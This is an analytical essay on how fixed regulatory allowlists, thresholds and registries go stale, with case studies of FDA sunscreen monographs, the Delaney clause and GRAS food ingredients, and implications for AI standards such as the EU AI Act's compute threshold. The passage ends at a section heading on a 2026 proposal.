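# How fixed safety allowlists go stale, and what that implies for AI standards

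## Approved lists, thresholds and registries, and how they are changed

An allowlist is a list of permitted things, and anything not on it is forbidden until someone adds it. A denylist is a list of forbidden things, and anything not on it is permitted. Regulators use both, especially for substances that people eat, rub into their skin or release into air and water. Computer security engineers use both to decide which programs may run on a machine. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an allowlist as "a documented list of specific elements that are allowed, per policy decision", and defines the opposite in the same words, with "blocked" in place of "allowed".

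European cosmetics law uses both denylists and allowlists in a single article of *Regulation (EC) No 1223/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). Annex II is a denylist of prohibited substances, and Annex III restricts others to certain uses. Annexes IV, V and VI are allowlists for colorants, preservatives and UV filters (the ingredients that stop ultraviolet light in a sunscreen). A product may contain ingredients of these three types only if they are listed, and only under the conditions in each entry.

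EU cosmetics law requires prior approval for some uses of an ingredient but not others. Suppose a company invents two ingredients, neither of them a nanomaterial or a suspected carcinogen, since those have separate rules. One makes a hand cream feel smoother. No allowlist covers that purpose, so the company may sell the cream once it has prepared a safety report and notified the European Commission, the EU's executive. If officials later doubt the ingredient's safety, they have to make the case for banning it. The other ingredient absorbs ultraviolet light. Nobody may use it as a UV filter in the EU until the Commission adds it to Annex VI, and whoever wants it listed has to provide the evidence. The manufacturer or importer is responsible for safety in both cases.

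Lawyers call this the burden of proof. The side that bears it must produce evidence, and loses if that evidence falls short. The burden matters most when little is known, which is usually the case with anything new. Without enough evidence, the hand cream stays on sale under a denylist, while the sunscreen stays off sale under an allowlist. Delay has the same effect, so a slow regulator leaves hazards on sale if it uses a denylist and keeps improvements off the market if it uses an allowlist. Once an item is on an allowlist, it stays there by default and the burden shifts to anyone who wants it removed, so an allowlist can be very strict about new items and quite lax about existing ones.

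As a rule of thumb, denylists suit populations too large or too variable to list in advance, according to IEEE, a professional body for engineers. An email provider, for example, cannot name every honest sender, but it can keep a list of known spammers. Allowlists suit small, predictable sets that change infrequently, such as the programs on an industrial control system. One of NIST's definitions of allowlisting also includes "a clear, concise, timely process for adding exceptions". Under that definition, a list that forbids by default and has no quick way to add exceptions is incomplete.

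### The life of a listed item

Sunscreens illustrate every stage of an entry on an approved list because US law regulates them as drugs. A company can sell a nonprescription drug in two ways. It can get approval for its own product through a drug application, or it can follow an over-the-counter (OTC) monograph, a public set of conditions for a whole category such as sunscreens or antacids. The monograph sets the permitted active ingredients, uses, doses, labelling and testing. A product that meets those conditions and the other general requirements does not need individual approval.

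To add a new ingredient to the monograph, a company files a request with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency first decides whether the request is fit to file, then reviews it and issues a proposed order. The public has at least 45 days to comment before FDA issues a final order. Companies can contest that order through dispute resolution, a hearing and the courts. FDA's *OTC Drug Review Process* gives the same steps for changing or removing an entry.

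Only FDA and "industry" can start the process. Industry here means anyone who markets, makes, processes or develops a drug. A patients' group does not fit that description, so it cannot file the request, though it can comment on a proposed order and lobby the agency.

A company that wants a new ingredient listed has to prepare the request and the data behind it. But companies have little reason to ask FDA to remove an ingredient they sell, so the work of building a case for removal will mostly fall on the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drugs* lists limited FDA resources among the old system's problems. Congress responded in 2020 with user fees, which the industry pays and which the law at first authorised for five years, according to FDLI's *OTC Monograph Reform Legislation Is Now Law* (2020).

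Approval nearly always comes with conditions of use. In the European Commission's *List of UV Filters Allowed in Cosmetic Products* (2026), the entry for the filter camphor benzalkonium methosulfate sets a maximum concentration of 6% in the finished product and refers to the scientific opinions on it. The list also has columns for body parts, warnings and the date of the last update. A regulator can therefore tighten an entry without deleting it, by lowering the percentage or adding a warning.

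FDA can issue an interim order that takes effect before the agency collects comments if a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, or if a label change could reasonably reduce the risk of a serious side effect. Companies have no equivalent fast route for a promising new ingredient.

Both FDA routes require someone to decide to start a review. The EU's cosmetics regulation sets a review schedule for one group of substances, those with the most serious classifications as causing cancer, mutations or harm to reproduction. It bans these substances, with narrow exceptions. If the Commission grants an exception, it must have its scientific committee reassess the substance as soon as safety concerns arise, and at least every five years.

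### Four instruments that look alike

An approved list, in the strict sense, determines who or what is admitted. One example in AI is the White House's "trusted partner" programme, whose member companies get access to the most advanced models before public release, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a numerical threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that exceeds a set value gets more scrutiny. Under US banking law, for example, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as "systemically important" and is supervised more closely. In AI, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The threshold doesn't determine which models are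 approved, so a developer may sell a model that exceeds it but takes on more duties.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, describe a registry as a central database that records for a government which products exist, how companies make them, and who is responsible for them. They want developers to register powerful models before release, but they argue against attaching any licence to the entry. One existing AI registry is the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, in which providers must enter certain systems before putting them on the market (European Commission, *Frequently Asked Questions*). An entry there shows that the provider has registered the system, not that officials have found it safe.

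A technical standard is a written specification of how to do or measure something, usually drafted by committees of experts outside government. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Following a standard is often voluntary, but a law can give a standard legal effect. Under the EU's cosmetics regulation, for example, authorities presume that a laboratory method is reliable if it follows the relevant official European standard and no other EU legislation applies.

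Real arrangements blur these categories, and their names are a poor guide to how they work. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* is closer to a registry than an allowlist. It lists devices with permission for sale in the United States, but that permission comes from one of three separate review routes, not from the list itself. FDA has described the list as based on public information and not exhaustive, so a device missing from it may be legal. REACH, the EU's system for chemicals, combines registration with authorisation. Companies register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year, and the most worrying substances also need special authorisation.

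Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the Commission also publishes a list of general-purpose models that present "systemic risk". The list is neither an allowlist nor a denylist, but developers of listed models take on obligations. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of their model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, in which case the developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Unlike with an allowlist, companies want to stay off this list, so the regulator has to watch for models that should be on it.

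### Some terms from AI

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers over and over until its outputs improve, and the total count of operations is a rough measure of how much effort went in. The EU's figure, 10<sup>25</sup>, is ten trillion trillion. A processor that managed a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 317 years to get there, and ten thousand of them working together would need about twelve days. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed. Policy documents mix the two up.)

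"Frontier model" is a looser term for one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition beyond that. Some people define the frontier by training computation, some by ability and risk, and some dismiss the word as hype. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a workable definition, which covers systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. The models that meet a definition of this kind change as the state of the art advances. Bommasani and colleagues named eight notable frontier models as of March 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3, and all eight no longer qualify under the one-year test.

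Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on smaller and more specialised data, to change what it does well or how it behaves. One company can fine-tune a model that another built, which makes it hard to say what obligations each has to the regulator.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to act, for example by giving it a set of programs and counting how many security flaws it finds. Leading developers use evaluations to apply capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes regulators' computation figures as a proxy for this ability. Computation has the practical advantage that developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

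### Who can change the text, and how fast

A list or threshold changes only as fast as the legal document that contains it. The slowest common form is a statute, a law that a legislature passes. (The EU calls its main kind of statute a "regulation", which in the United States usually means a rule made by an agency.) The EU amended its AI Act by statute in 2026, and the process was quick for EU legislation. The procedure opened in 2025, Parliament adopted its position at first reading on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July.

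An agency rule sits one level down. The legislature gives an agency power over a subject, and the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final text with the force of law. Until March 2020, every change to an OTC monograph had to go through a three-phase version of this process. The Congressional Research Service notes that some monographs stayed unfinished for decades, while the drugs remained on sale without a final decision on whether they were safe and effective. FDA acknowledges in *Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drug Monograph Process* that it could not make changes quickly even for significant safety concerns. It has also called rulemaking a hurdle for new products, so the procedure slowed additions to the list as well as safety changes.

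Congress replaced it with the administrative order, a decision that an agency issues under a shorter procedure set by statute. New sunscreen ingredients now go through this procedure, which consists of a proposed order, a comment period and a final order. FDA already approved individual new drugs by order, but the switch still required a statute because an agency usually cannot give itself a faster procedure. Congress made the change in the CARES Act, an emergency law from the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic.

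The EU's nearest equivalent is the delegated act. Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) pass a law that lets the Commission amend specified parts of it. The AI Act does this for its computation threshold, and Article 97 sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, either of which can block it within three months. Either can extend that period by three months, and the act can take effect sooner if both say they won't object. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. Either can also revoke it at any time. The automatic renewal makes this a milder limit than a sunset clause, under which a rule ends on a set date unless someone renews it.

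A delegated act may wait up to six months for objections, in addition to the time the Commission takes to draft it, and an American order must allow at least 45 days for comment, in addition to FDA's review. Even a fast procedure has no effect until someone with the staff and data decides to use it, and an authority can leave a figure unchanged for years although changing it would be easy.

The cases below come from food, cosmetics, chemicals and AI, and the same three questions apply to each. Can new items be added at a cost and speed that someone will accept? Can old items be removed when new evidence suggests they are unsafe? And can a company bypass the list, as American food makers can by deciding for themselves that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS)?

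## How an approved list goes stale

Ossification means that a rule or list stays fixed because changing it is harder than leaving it alone, even though the facts behind it have changed. An approved list can ossify through entry stall, the failure to admit new items that would meet the list's purpose, or exit stall, the failure to drop items that no longer do. The test for admission can also go out of date, and an agency that applies it faithfully may then remove items that its own scientists think are harmless.

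The legal scholar Thomas McGarity gave the best-known account of why this happens in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). He credits the word "ossification" to a former general counsel of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). McGarity argued that the ordinary American procedure for making rules had gained so many extra steps that agencies were looking for ways around it. Formally, an agency need only add a short explanation to its final rule. But from the 1970s courts began to take a "hard look" at rules, and agencies had to explain their choices in detail, consider alternatives and respond to every material comment. Presidents and Congress also required economic analyses. A company that dislikes a rule can hire consultants to attack every detail, and the agency has to answer each point in case a court sends the whole rule back over one it missed.

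McGarity expected agencies to propose fewer rules, abandon more of them, and set policy through guidance documents or individual cases. His argument also covers existing rules, which matter more for lists. McGarity (2013), in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity*, told a Senate subcommittee that once an agency has gone through the expense and turmoil of writing a rule, it has every incentive to leave it alone. Even a legal duty to review a rule may not overcome this. EPA must re-examine its main air quality standards every five years, and according to McGarity it has rarely finished a review without being sued.

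### How general is the slowdown?

The theory was popular for twenty years before anyone tested it on a large set of rules. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected every rule that the US Department of the Interior proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990, about 2,800 in all. They compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when rulemaking had supposedly stalled.

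| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within one year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |

Rules got slower, but the department issued over 50% more of them per year in the later period and abandoned hardly any more than before. Only seventeen rules in the set took five years or longer. Yackee and Yackee also think the public got something in return for the delay. In 1959 the Park Service could dismiss all comments on a rule in one sentence, without saying what they were or whether there were any. In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words replying to comments on a rule about structures and signs in a single Washington park.

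An earlier study by the same two researchers, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, and its results also largely contradicted the theory. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and found that those agencies still issue numerous rules.

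Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that these averages mostly reflect routine rules, which nobody claims are stuck, and that the problem lies with the hundred or so rules a year that have large economic effects. Pierce also objected that the Interior data measure time only from the published proposal, although much of the work comes earlier. A study of ninety EPA rules found that the agency spent about four years preparing a proposal and another year and a half finalising it. Pierce applies that ratio to the Interior rules and estimates a total of six to eight years for most of them. That estimate is doubtful because EPA's air pollution rules are much more complex than most Interior rules.

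The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. McGarity conceded in 2013 that the process works reasonably well for rules of little consequence, and Yackee and Yackee accept that some rules get stuck. Pierce admits that nobody has systematically studied the high-stakes rules, so the strong form of the theory rests on case studies.

The Interior Department's data suggest that adding even one ingredient to a list can be slow. The department's slowest large group of rules came under the Endangered Species Act, and many of those rules add a species to a protected list based on scientific evidence. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished fewer than 60% of them within a year, compared with nearly all its other rules. A count of proposals also misses requests that never become proposals, which describes what happened to sunscreens quite well. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they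 could not test for this.

### The American sunscreen list

FDA created its monograph system in 1972, when it sorted thousands of nonprescription drugs already on sale into 26 categories. *Over-the-Counter Drugs* (2020), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the history of the sunscreen category. An advisory panel recommended 21 active ingredients in 1978, and FDA proposed 20 in 1993. FDA then added two and dropped six because manufacturers showed no interest in developing technical standards for those six, so the final list of 1999 had 16.

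That list did not take effect. FDA suspended it in 2001 because it had not settled how companies should test and label protection against UVA, the ultraviolet light that goes deepest into the skin. For almost two decades, FDA chose not to act against sunscreens that used the 16 ingredients and met its other conditions, while companies with new filters tried to get them onto the suspended list.

Filters that first went on sale abroad after the system began got a route onto the list in 2002. The applicant had to show at least five continuous years of sales in a country, and then provide safety and effectiveness data. Companies applied for eight filters between 2002 and 2009. GAO's *Sunscreen* (2017) found that FDA took between about six and thirteen years to give each one a first answer. All eight answers were the same: the data were insufficient. (Americans could buy one of the eight, ecamsule,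 in four products that FDA had approved individually as drugs. The other seven were available only abroad.)

FDA officials blamed the multi-stage rulemaking process and a lack of staff. In 2014, when Congress stepped in, FDA had funding for 18 full-time employees to review the monographs for all nonprescription drugs, which covered an estimated 100,000 products.

### A law that sped up the answers

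Congress tried to fix this with deadlines in the Sunscreen Innovation Act of November 2014. FDA had 60 days to decide whether a new application was eligible and 300 days to issue a proposed order after accepting the data for review. If FDA missed a deadline, the applicant could take the request to the office of the FDA commissioner. The Act also moved decisions on new sunscreen ingredients from rulemaking to administrative orders, six years before Congress did the same for other nonprescription drugs.

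FDA reported to Congress that it had met all the Act's deadlines for processing requests, and no applicant had to use the appeal to the commissioner. But the Act added no ingredients to the approved list. It set a time limit for an answer, which FDA could meet by saying that it needed more data. FDA had already sent six of the eight answers in the nine months before the Act passed, though some applicants doubted that it would have looked at their files without pressure from Congress.

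FDA did miss a different deadline, much as McGarity would have predicted. It had to finish the sunscreen list itself by November 2019, but the proposal it published that February received nearly 15,000 comments. About 1,100 were unique, and more than 100 came with long attachments such as scientific studies.

By October 2017 no company had supplied any of the data FDA wanted for the eight filters, and most of the people GAO interviewed described a standstill. The companies told GAO that the tests would cost millions of dollars or take several years. Profit margins on sunscreen ingredients can be low, and once a filter is on the list any manufacturer can use it, so competitors benefit from tests they didn't pay for. Some of the tests required animals, which could cause trouble for firms that also sell in Europe, where the law restricts animal testing of cosmetics. Some companies preferred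 to spend the money on newer filters.

### The case for caution

FDA had a serious reason to ask for more, so this is not just a story about a slow agency. When it began work on the list in the 1970s, scientists assumed that sunscreen stayed on the skin, and people used less of it. Official advice is now to apply it generously and reapply it every two hours, so someone who follows the advice may cover most of their body several times a day for decades.

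FDA therefore asked for a "maximal usage trial". Volunteers apply the highest proposed concentration to at least 75% of their skin, and researchers measure how much reaches the blood. If the level stays below 0.5 nanograms per millilitre, and nothing else looks worrying, FDA will waive some of the animal tests for cancer and harm to reproduction. If the level is higher, the company has to run those tests.

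Applicants told GAO that they had never heard of anyone running this trial on a sunscreen, and that the threshold was unrealistically low. FDA scientists then ran it on filters already sold in the United States. In the first trial, published in 2019, 24 people applied commercial sunscreens four times a day for four days, and all four filters tested exceeded the threshold. In the second, published in 2020 with 48 participants, all six filters exceeded it after a single application. The trials showed that the old assumption was wrong, but they did not show that the filters do any harm, and the researchers did not advise people to stop using sunscreen.

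Applicants also asked why years of sales in Europe did not count for more. FDA replied that side-effect reports can reveal a rash but are poor at revealing a small rise in cancer after a lifetime of use. It also had reason to be stricter about the list than about a single product, because companies can put a listed ingredient into many different lotions and sprays without asking FDA again, and other ingredients in the formula can change how much of the filter the skin absorbs.

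The weak point in FDA's position is that it applied the new standard mainly to new ingredients. In 2019 it proposed to classify only two of the 16 listed ingredients, zinc oxide and titanium dioxide, as safe and effective. It considered two others unsafe and said it lacked the data to judge the remaining twelve. All of them stayed on sale. Doctors treat nearly five million Americans for skin cancer each year, and some of the people GAO interviewed thought the newer filters could protect better against UVA. If so, the delay may also have caused some harm, which nobody seems to have measured.

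### Bemotrizinol

Congress tried again in March 2020 with the CARES Act, which extended administrative orders to all monograph drugs. The Act also introduced user fees, which came to about $22 million from manufacturers' facilities in the first year, plus $100,000 or $500,000 for each request to change a monograph. If a company gets a new ingredient listed under the Act, then for 18 months no competitor may use it without a licence.

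Bemotrizinol, which blocks both UVA and UVB, was one of the original eight. GAO lists the German company BASF as its sponsor in the first round. The successful request came from a different firm, DSM, now part of dsm-firmenich. CBS News reports that DSM began a new round of studies for FDA in 2019. According to the law firm Covington, these included a maximal usage trial, a skin cancer study and studies of reproductive harm.

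DSM filed its request on 23 September 2024. FDA published a proposed order on 12 December 2025, about three months before its target date, and took comments until 26 January. The final order, FDA's *Amending Over-the-Counter Monograph M020* (2026), came on 10 June 2026 and took effect on 9 August. It allows bemotrizinol at concentrations of up to 6% for adults and for children from six months old. The process took over 20 months from request to final order. Venable's *FDA Clears the Way for Bemotrizinol* (2026) gives this as roughly 15 months, which is actually the time to the proposed order. Bemotrizinol is the first new filter on the list since the late 1990s and, according to FDA, the first new ingredient on any monograph under the CARES Act procedure.

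The final order came 21 years and two months after the first application in April 2005. FDA took more than nine and a half years to give its first answer. Almost ten more years passed before a company submitted the data, and the new review took less than two years. So FDA and the industry each account for about half of the delay.

### Which change mattered?

| | Sunscreen Innovation Act (2014) | CARES Act (2020) |
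|---|---|---|
| Form of decision on a new filter | Administrative order | Administrative order |
| Time limits | Deadlines in the statute | Performance goals tied to the fees |
| Extra money for FDA | None | User fees |
| Exclusive rights for the applicant | None | 18 months |
| New filters added | None | One, by June 2026 |

The switch to orders cannot explain the difference, because the first law already allowed orders for new sunscreen filters. The switch probably did save time once the data existed. FDA officials had estimated that rulemaking would take at least six years and an order less than two, and bemotrizinol took less than two. The fees may also have saved time by paying for reviewers. But GAO had warned in 2017 that funding for FDA would not add any filters unless companies also produced the data.

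That leaves the exclusive rights as the best explanation, since they directly address the complaint that whoever paid for the tests would be paying for everyone. The timing is a slight problem, because DSM began its studies in 2019 and the law passed in 2020. But FDA and the industry had been negotiating the reform for years by then, so the company may have expected it. DSM also had a good ingredient to test, because FDA found that little bemotrizinol passes through the skin, which made the remaining safety questions easier to answer than they would be for some older filters.

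All this rests on one ingredient, the only success in six years. Covington notes that FDA was slow to get the new system going, and that this was its first proposed order in response to a company's request. Exclusivity also delays competitors, and Venable expects sunscreens from other manufacturers only in 2028 or later. Still, comparing the two laws is useful because it shows that faster procedure did nothing while nobody had a reason to pay for the evidence.

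### Red No. 3 and BHA

Old ingredients have also been slow to come off the sunscreen list. In 2019, FDA proposed to classify two of them, PABA and trolamine salicylate, as unsafe. The 2026 order bars manufacturers from combining bemotrizinol with either one, which suggests that both were still on the list.

Some delays in food regulation have been longer. Red No. 3 is a cherry-red dye used in sweets, icing and maraschino cherries. In 1969, FDA gave it a permanent listing for food and swallowed medicines, but only a provisional one for cosmetics. In the 1980s, studies found thyroid tumours in male rats that ate large amounts of it. FDA ended the provisional listing in January 1990, which took the dye out of cosmetics and skin medicines, and said that it planned to withdraw the food listing too. It did so 35 years later, in January 2025, after consumer groups petitioned for it in 2022. Food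 companies have until January 2027 to stop using the dye.

The rat studies were the same for both uses, but the consequences of FDA doing nothing were different. A provisional listing expires unless FDA extends it, so the agency had to decide about cosmetics. A permanent listing has no end date, and repealing it would have required a new rulemaking over a risk that FDA considered negligible. In FDA's view, the dye causes tumours in male rats through a hormonal process that does not occur in people, and people eat far less of it than the rats did. Repeal was understandably never a top priority. The petition changed that, because FDA has to answer a formal petition.

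Butylated hydroxyanisole (BHA) is a preservative that stops fats from going rancid. FDA has permitted it in food since the late 1950s. In the early 1980s, researchers in Japan found that it caused tumours in the forestomachs of rats. In 1991 the US National Toxicology Program, which assesses cancer hazards for the government, classified it as "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen". FDA opened a new review of BHA in 2026, 35 years after that classification.

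The evidence against BHA is debatable because humans have no forestomach and the rats received very high doses. An official who looked at the data in 1991 could reasonably have decided to keep BHA on the list. But the classification came from another agency and did not oblige FDA to reopen the question, and FDA had no schedule for rechecking ingredients it had already approved. The review may well clear BHA. Even so, someone reading the list can't tell whether the agency has recently weighed the evidence for an entry or has not considered it in decades.

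### The Delaney clause

FDA removed Red No. 3 from food even though it did not think the dye was dangerous. The Delaney clause required this. Congress added the clause to food additive law in 1958 and to colour additive law in 1960. It bars FDA from treating an additive as safe if the additive causes cancer in people or animals, with no exception for tiny doses or for tumours that arise through a process that does not occur in humans.

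The rule made more sense when Congress wrote it. Scientists knew of few carcinogens and had no good way to estimate the risk from a small dose, so zero was the only limit they could easily defend. Chemists could not detect very small traces anyway. Since then, chemists have learned to detect much smaller amounts, and toxicologists have worked out why some chemicals cause tumours in rats but probably not in people. The clause does not allow for either change.

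In 1986 FDA tried to exempt trivial risks by approving two cosmetic dyes that cause cancer in laboratory animals. It estimated the lifetime risk to a user at one in 9 million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. At the second rate, we would expect less than one extra case of cancer if everyone on Earth used the dye. A federal appeals court ruled against FDA the next year, in *Public Citizen v. Young*, because the clause allowed no exception however small the risk. In 2018 FDA withdrew approval from six synthetic flavourings for the same reason, though it said they posed no risk to public health as companies used them. Congress loosened the rule for pesticide residues in 1996, when it took them out of the clause and required "a reasonable certainty of no harm" instead.

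A rule this blunt leaves an agency little room to give in to industry pressure, and outsiders can enforce it without first proving that anyone has fallen ill. Without it, Red No. 3 would probably still be legal in American food. Whether that would be bad depends on how far one trusts FDA's reading of the rat studies. But every removal uses staff time that could go to one of the many more serious hazards FDA faces.

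The clause is also less strict than it sounds. It applies only after FDA finds that an additive causes cancer, and it sets no deadline for FDA to make that finding or act on it. FDA had made that finding about Red No. 3 by 1990, but the dye stayed in food for another 35 years.

The sunscreen standard works differently. An ingredient has to be "generally recognized as safe and effective", and FDA says that this standard has not changed, but the agency can change the evidence it asks for. When scientists learned that filters pass through the skin, FDA was able to ask for absorption data without a new law. This flexibility also left companies uncertain about what they would have to provide. One told GAO that it could not be sure FDA would stop at the tests it had already requested.

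## Self-certified ingredients and the American food list

Unlike makers of new sunscreen filters, companies with a new food ingredient often don't have to wait for FDA. Congress has required FDA approval for food additives since 1958, but it exempts any substance that is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) in its intended use. The company itself decides whether its substance qualifies, and it doesn't have to tell FDA. Food companies have been able to do this for nearly 70 years, according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026).

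### How a company certifies its own ingredient

The exemption was sensibly meant to spare FDA from approving ingredients such as vinegar. People originally understood it to cover common ingredients like this, according to Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues (2026) in *From Voluntary to Mandatory*. But the legal test is broader. It requires experts "qualified by scientific training and experience" to generally recognise that the substance has been adequately shown to be safe, so an ingredient invented last year can pass. GRAS status also doesn't depend on any decision by FDA, as JD Supra's *FDA's Focus on Self-Affirmed GRAS* explains, so companies don't have to apply for it.

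Suppose a company has extracted a new protein from a seed and wants to put it in snack bars. It starts by specifying which foods will contain the protein, how much, and for what purpose, because GRAS status applies to a particular use of a substance rather than to the substance in general. For example, FDA lists caffeine as GRAS in cola but has objected to companies that put it in alcoholic drinks.

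Next the company gathers its evidence. The safety standard is the same as for an approved additive, "a reasonable certainty of no harm", and FDA expects the same quantity and quality of data. For foods in common use before 1958, long experience can replace the studies. *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, FDA's economic analysis for a rule it proposed in 2026, sets out two further conditions. All the data needed to establish safety must be public, and qualified experts must generally accept the conclusion. On paper, these conditions make GRAS status harder to get than approval.

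The company usually shows expert agreement by convening a panel. It picks and pays a few scientists, or hires a consulting firm to do so, and the scientists read the file and sign a statement. The law doesn't require a panel, and a few signatures are fairly weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

The company can then start selling. It can also send FDA a GRAS notice giving its finding and reasons. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification Requirement* (2026) lists FDA's three possible replies: that it has no questions, that the notice doesn't provide a sufficient basis, or that it has stopped its evaluation at the company's request. A "no questions" letter helps reassure customers, but it isn't an approval. If the company sends no notice, it can keep its file to itself.

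A company that gets this wrong is breaking the law. If the protein isn't GRAS, it is an unapproved food additive, and FDA can have the snack bars seized or ask for criminal penalties, but only if it finds out about the protein.

### From a list to a mailbox

After 1958, the FDA published lists of ingredients it regarded as GRAS, such as salt, pepper and baking powder. It never tried to list everything, and an ingredient missing from the lists could still be legal, so these were not allowlists in the strict sense.

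President Nixon ordered a review of the GRAS list after studies in rats linked cyclamate, a sweetener that had been on it, to cancer. FDA brought in outside scientists to re-examine the listed substances one by one. Companies could also petition FDA to issue a regulation affirming that an ingredient was GRAS.

Companies had little reason to seek affirmation, since it meant waiting for a rulemaking to get an official confirmation that the law didn't require. In 1997 FDA proposed to replace affirmation petitions with voluntary notices, and it began accepting notices the next year under a pilot programme. By the time it made the rule final in 2016, 19 years after proposing it, FDA had processed 638 notices, against 25 petitions in the decade before the pilot, according to JD Supra. That is about fourteen times as many per year, though FDA does less for each one, since a letter saying that it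 has no questions commits it to much less than a regulation does.

Public interest groups challenged the 2016 rule in court, arguing that FDA had given companies a decision that Congress assigned to the agency. A federal court upheld the rule, so companies could still legally certify their own ingredients without notifying FDA.

Companies can still use the other official route, a food additive petition. It leads to a regulation that any competitor can rely on, the same problem that held back sunscreen filters. But food companies, unlike sunscreen makers, could certify the ingredient themselves.

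Food packaging suggests that companies will choose official review when it benefits them. A chemical that touches food, such as a coating inside a can, may qualify as GRAS. But FDA also runs a separate notification programme for these chemicals, and a successful notification covers only the company that filed it. FDA says that companies generally prefer this programme because it offers exclusivity, and that they rarely send GRAS notices for packaging.

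### How many substances, and who judged them

GAO, the auditor that later examined the sunscreen list, reviewed GRAS in 2010. According to Reynolds and colleagues, its main finding was that FDA and the public still lacked information about GRAS ingredients because notices were voluntary. GAO recommended that companies give FDA basic information about every GRAS finding, and that FDA limit conflicts of interest on expert panels and recheck old ingredients more systematically. An audit of this kind can show that FDA has no means of spotting a dangerous ingredient, but not whether any of the ingredients are dangerous.

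The usual estimate of the gap, 1,000 substances, comes from a 2011 study by Neltner and colleagues, who interviewed people in the food industry and reviewed public notices and reports. It leaves out most flavourings and ingredients in common use before 1958. FDA now treats 1,000 as the minimum, with 2,000 as its main estimate and 3,000 as the maximum. The maximum is a guess, to allow for the years since 2011 and for general uncertainty. FDA still has to rely on interviews from fifteen years ago, which is probably better evidence of the problem than the number itself.

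Flavourings add considerably to the total. A panel at the Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association (FEMA), a trade group, evaluates them. FDA counts 3,016 substances that the panel has evaluated, of which FDA regulations separately authorise 1,256 as flavours and prohibit 20. The other 1,740 are on the market because of the panel's finding.

Neltner and colleagues later examined who had made the safety findings in the notices that companies sent to FDA. In every case it was an employee of the manufacturer, an employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer had hired, or a panel that the manufacturer or the firm had selected. This is strong evidence of a conflict of interest because it covers the whole set of notices and not just a sample of bad ones, but it is weak evidence about safety because a paid expert can still be right. The study also covers only findings that companies were willing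 to show FDA, and nobody outside the companies knows who made the rest.

Campaigners often cite a count by the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, which found that nearly all the food chemicals introduced since 2000 came in as GRAS and hardly any through additive petitions. The count shows convincingly that the exemption has become the normal route. But FDA must have seen some of these chemicals, although people sometimes quote the count as if it had seen none. The count can include only substances that someone has disclosed, and companies have sent FDA over a thousand notices.

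FDA's records of those notices are the best available evidence on quality. They cover every notice the agency filed between February 1998 and March 2025, for human and animal food combined.

| Outcome | Notices | Share of those resolved |
|---|---|---|
| FDA had no questions | 961 | 79% |
| FDA stopped evaluating at the company's request | 231 | 19% |
| FDA found an insufficient basis | 23 | 2% |
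| Still pending | 94 | – |

A company may withdraw a notice for harmless reasons or because it expects an unfavorable answer. FDA therefore estimates that between 2.3% and 20.9% of future submissions will be inadequate. At those rates, about 46 to 418 of 2,000 unreported substances would have safety files that FDA would not accept as they stand. The true number could be higher, because a company with a weak case has more reason not to report a substance, or lower, if most of the unreported substances are minor variations on familiar ones. An ingredient with an inadequate file lacks sufficient evidence of safety, but it may not be harmful.

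Evidence of actual harm is limited to a few cases. The best known is tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA received about 400 reports in 2022 of people falling ill after eating food that contained tara flour, and had never received a notice for the ingredient. Covington (2026) reports that FDA has also pointed to stevia leaf extracts, delta-8 THC (a relative of the main drug in cannabis) and the herb ashwagandha. In each case FDA learned of a potentially unsafe or unlawful use only after products were on sale or people had reported problems.

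Cases like tara flour come to light because people get sick quickly and can name what they ate. If an ingredient slightly raised the risk of heart disease over thirty years, nobody would trace the extra cases back to it. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe, though the large number of unreported substances is also only weak evidence of danger. FDA says it lacks the data to quantify the benefits of its new rule, and it has asked the public for information on illness and deaths.

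### The 2026 proposal

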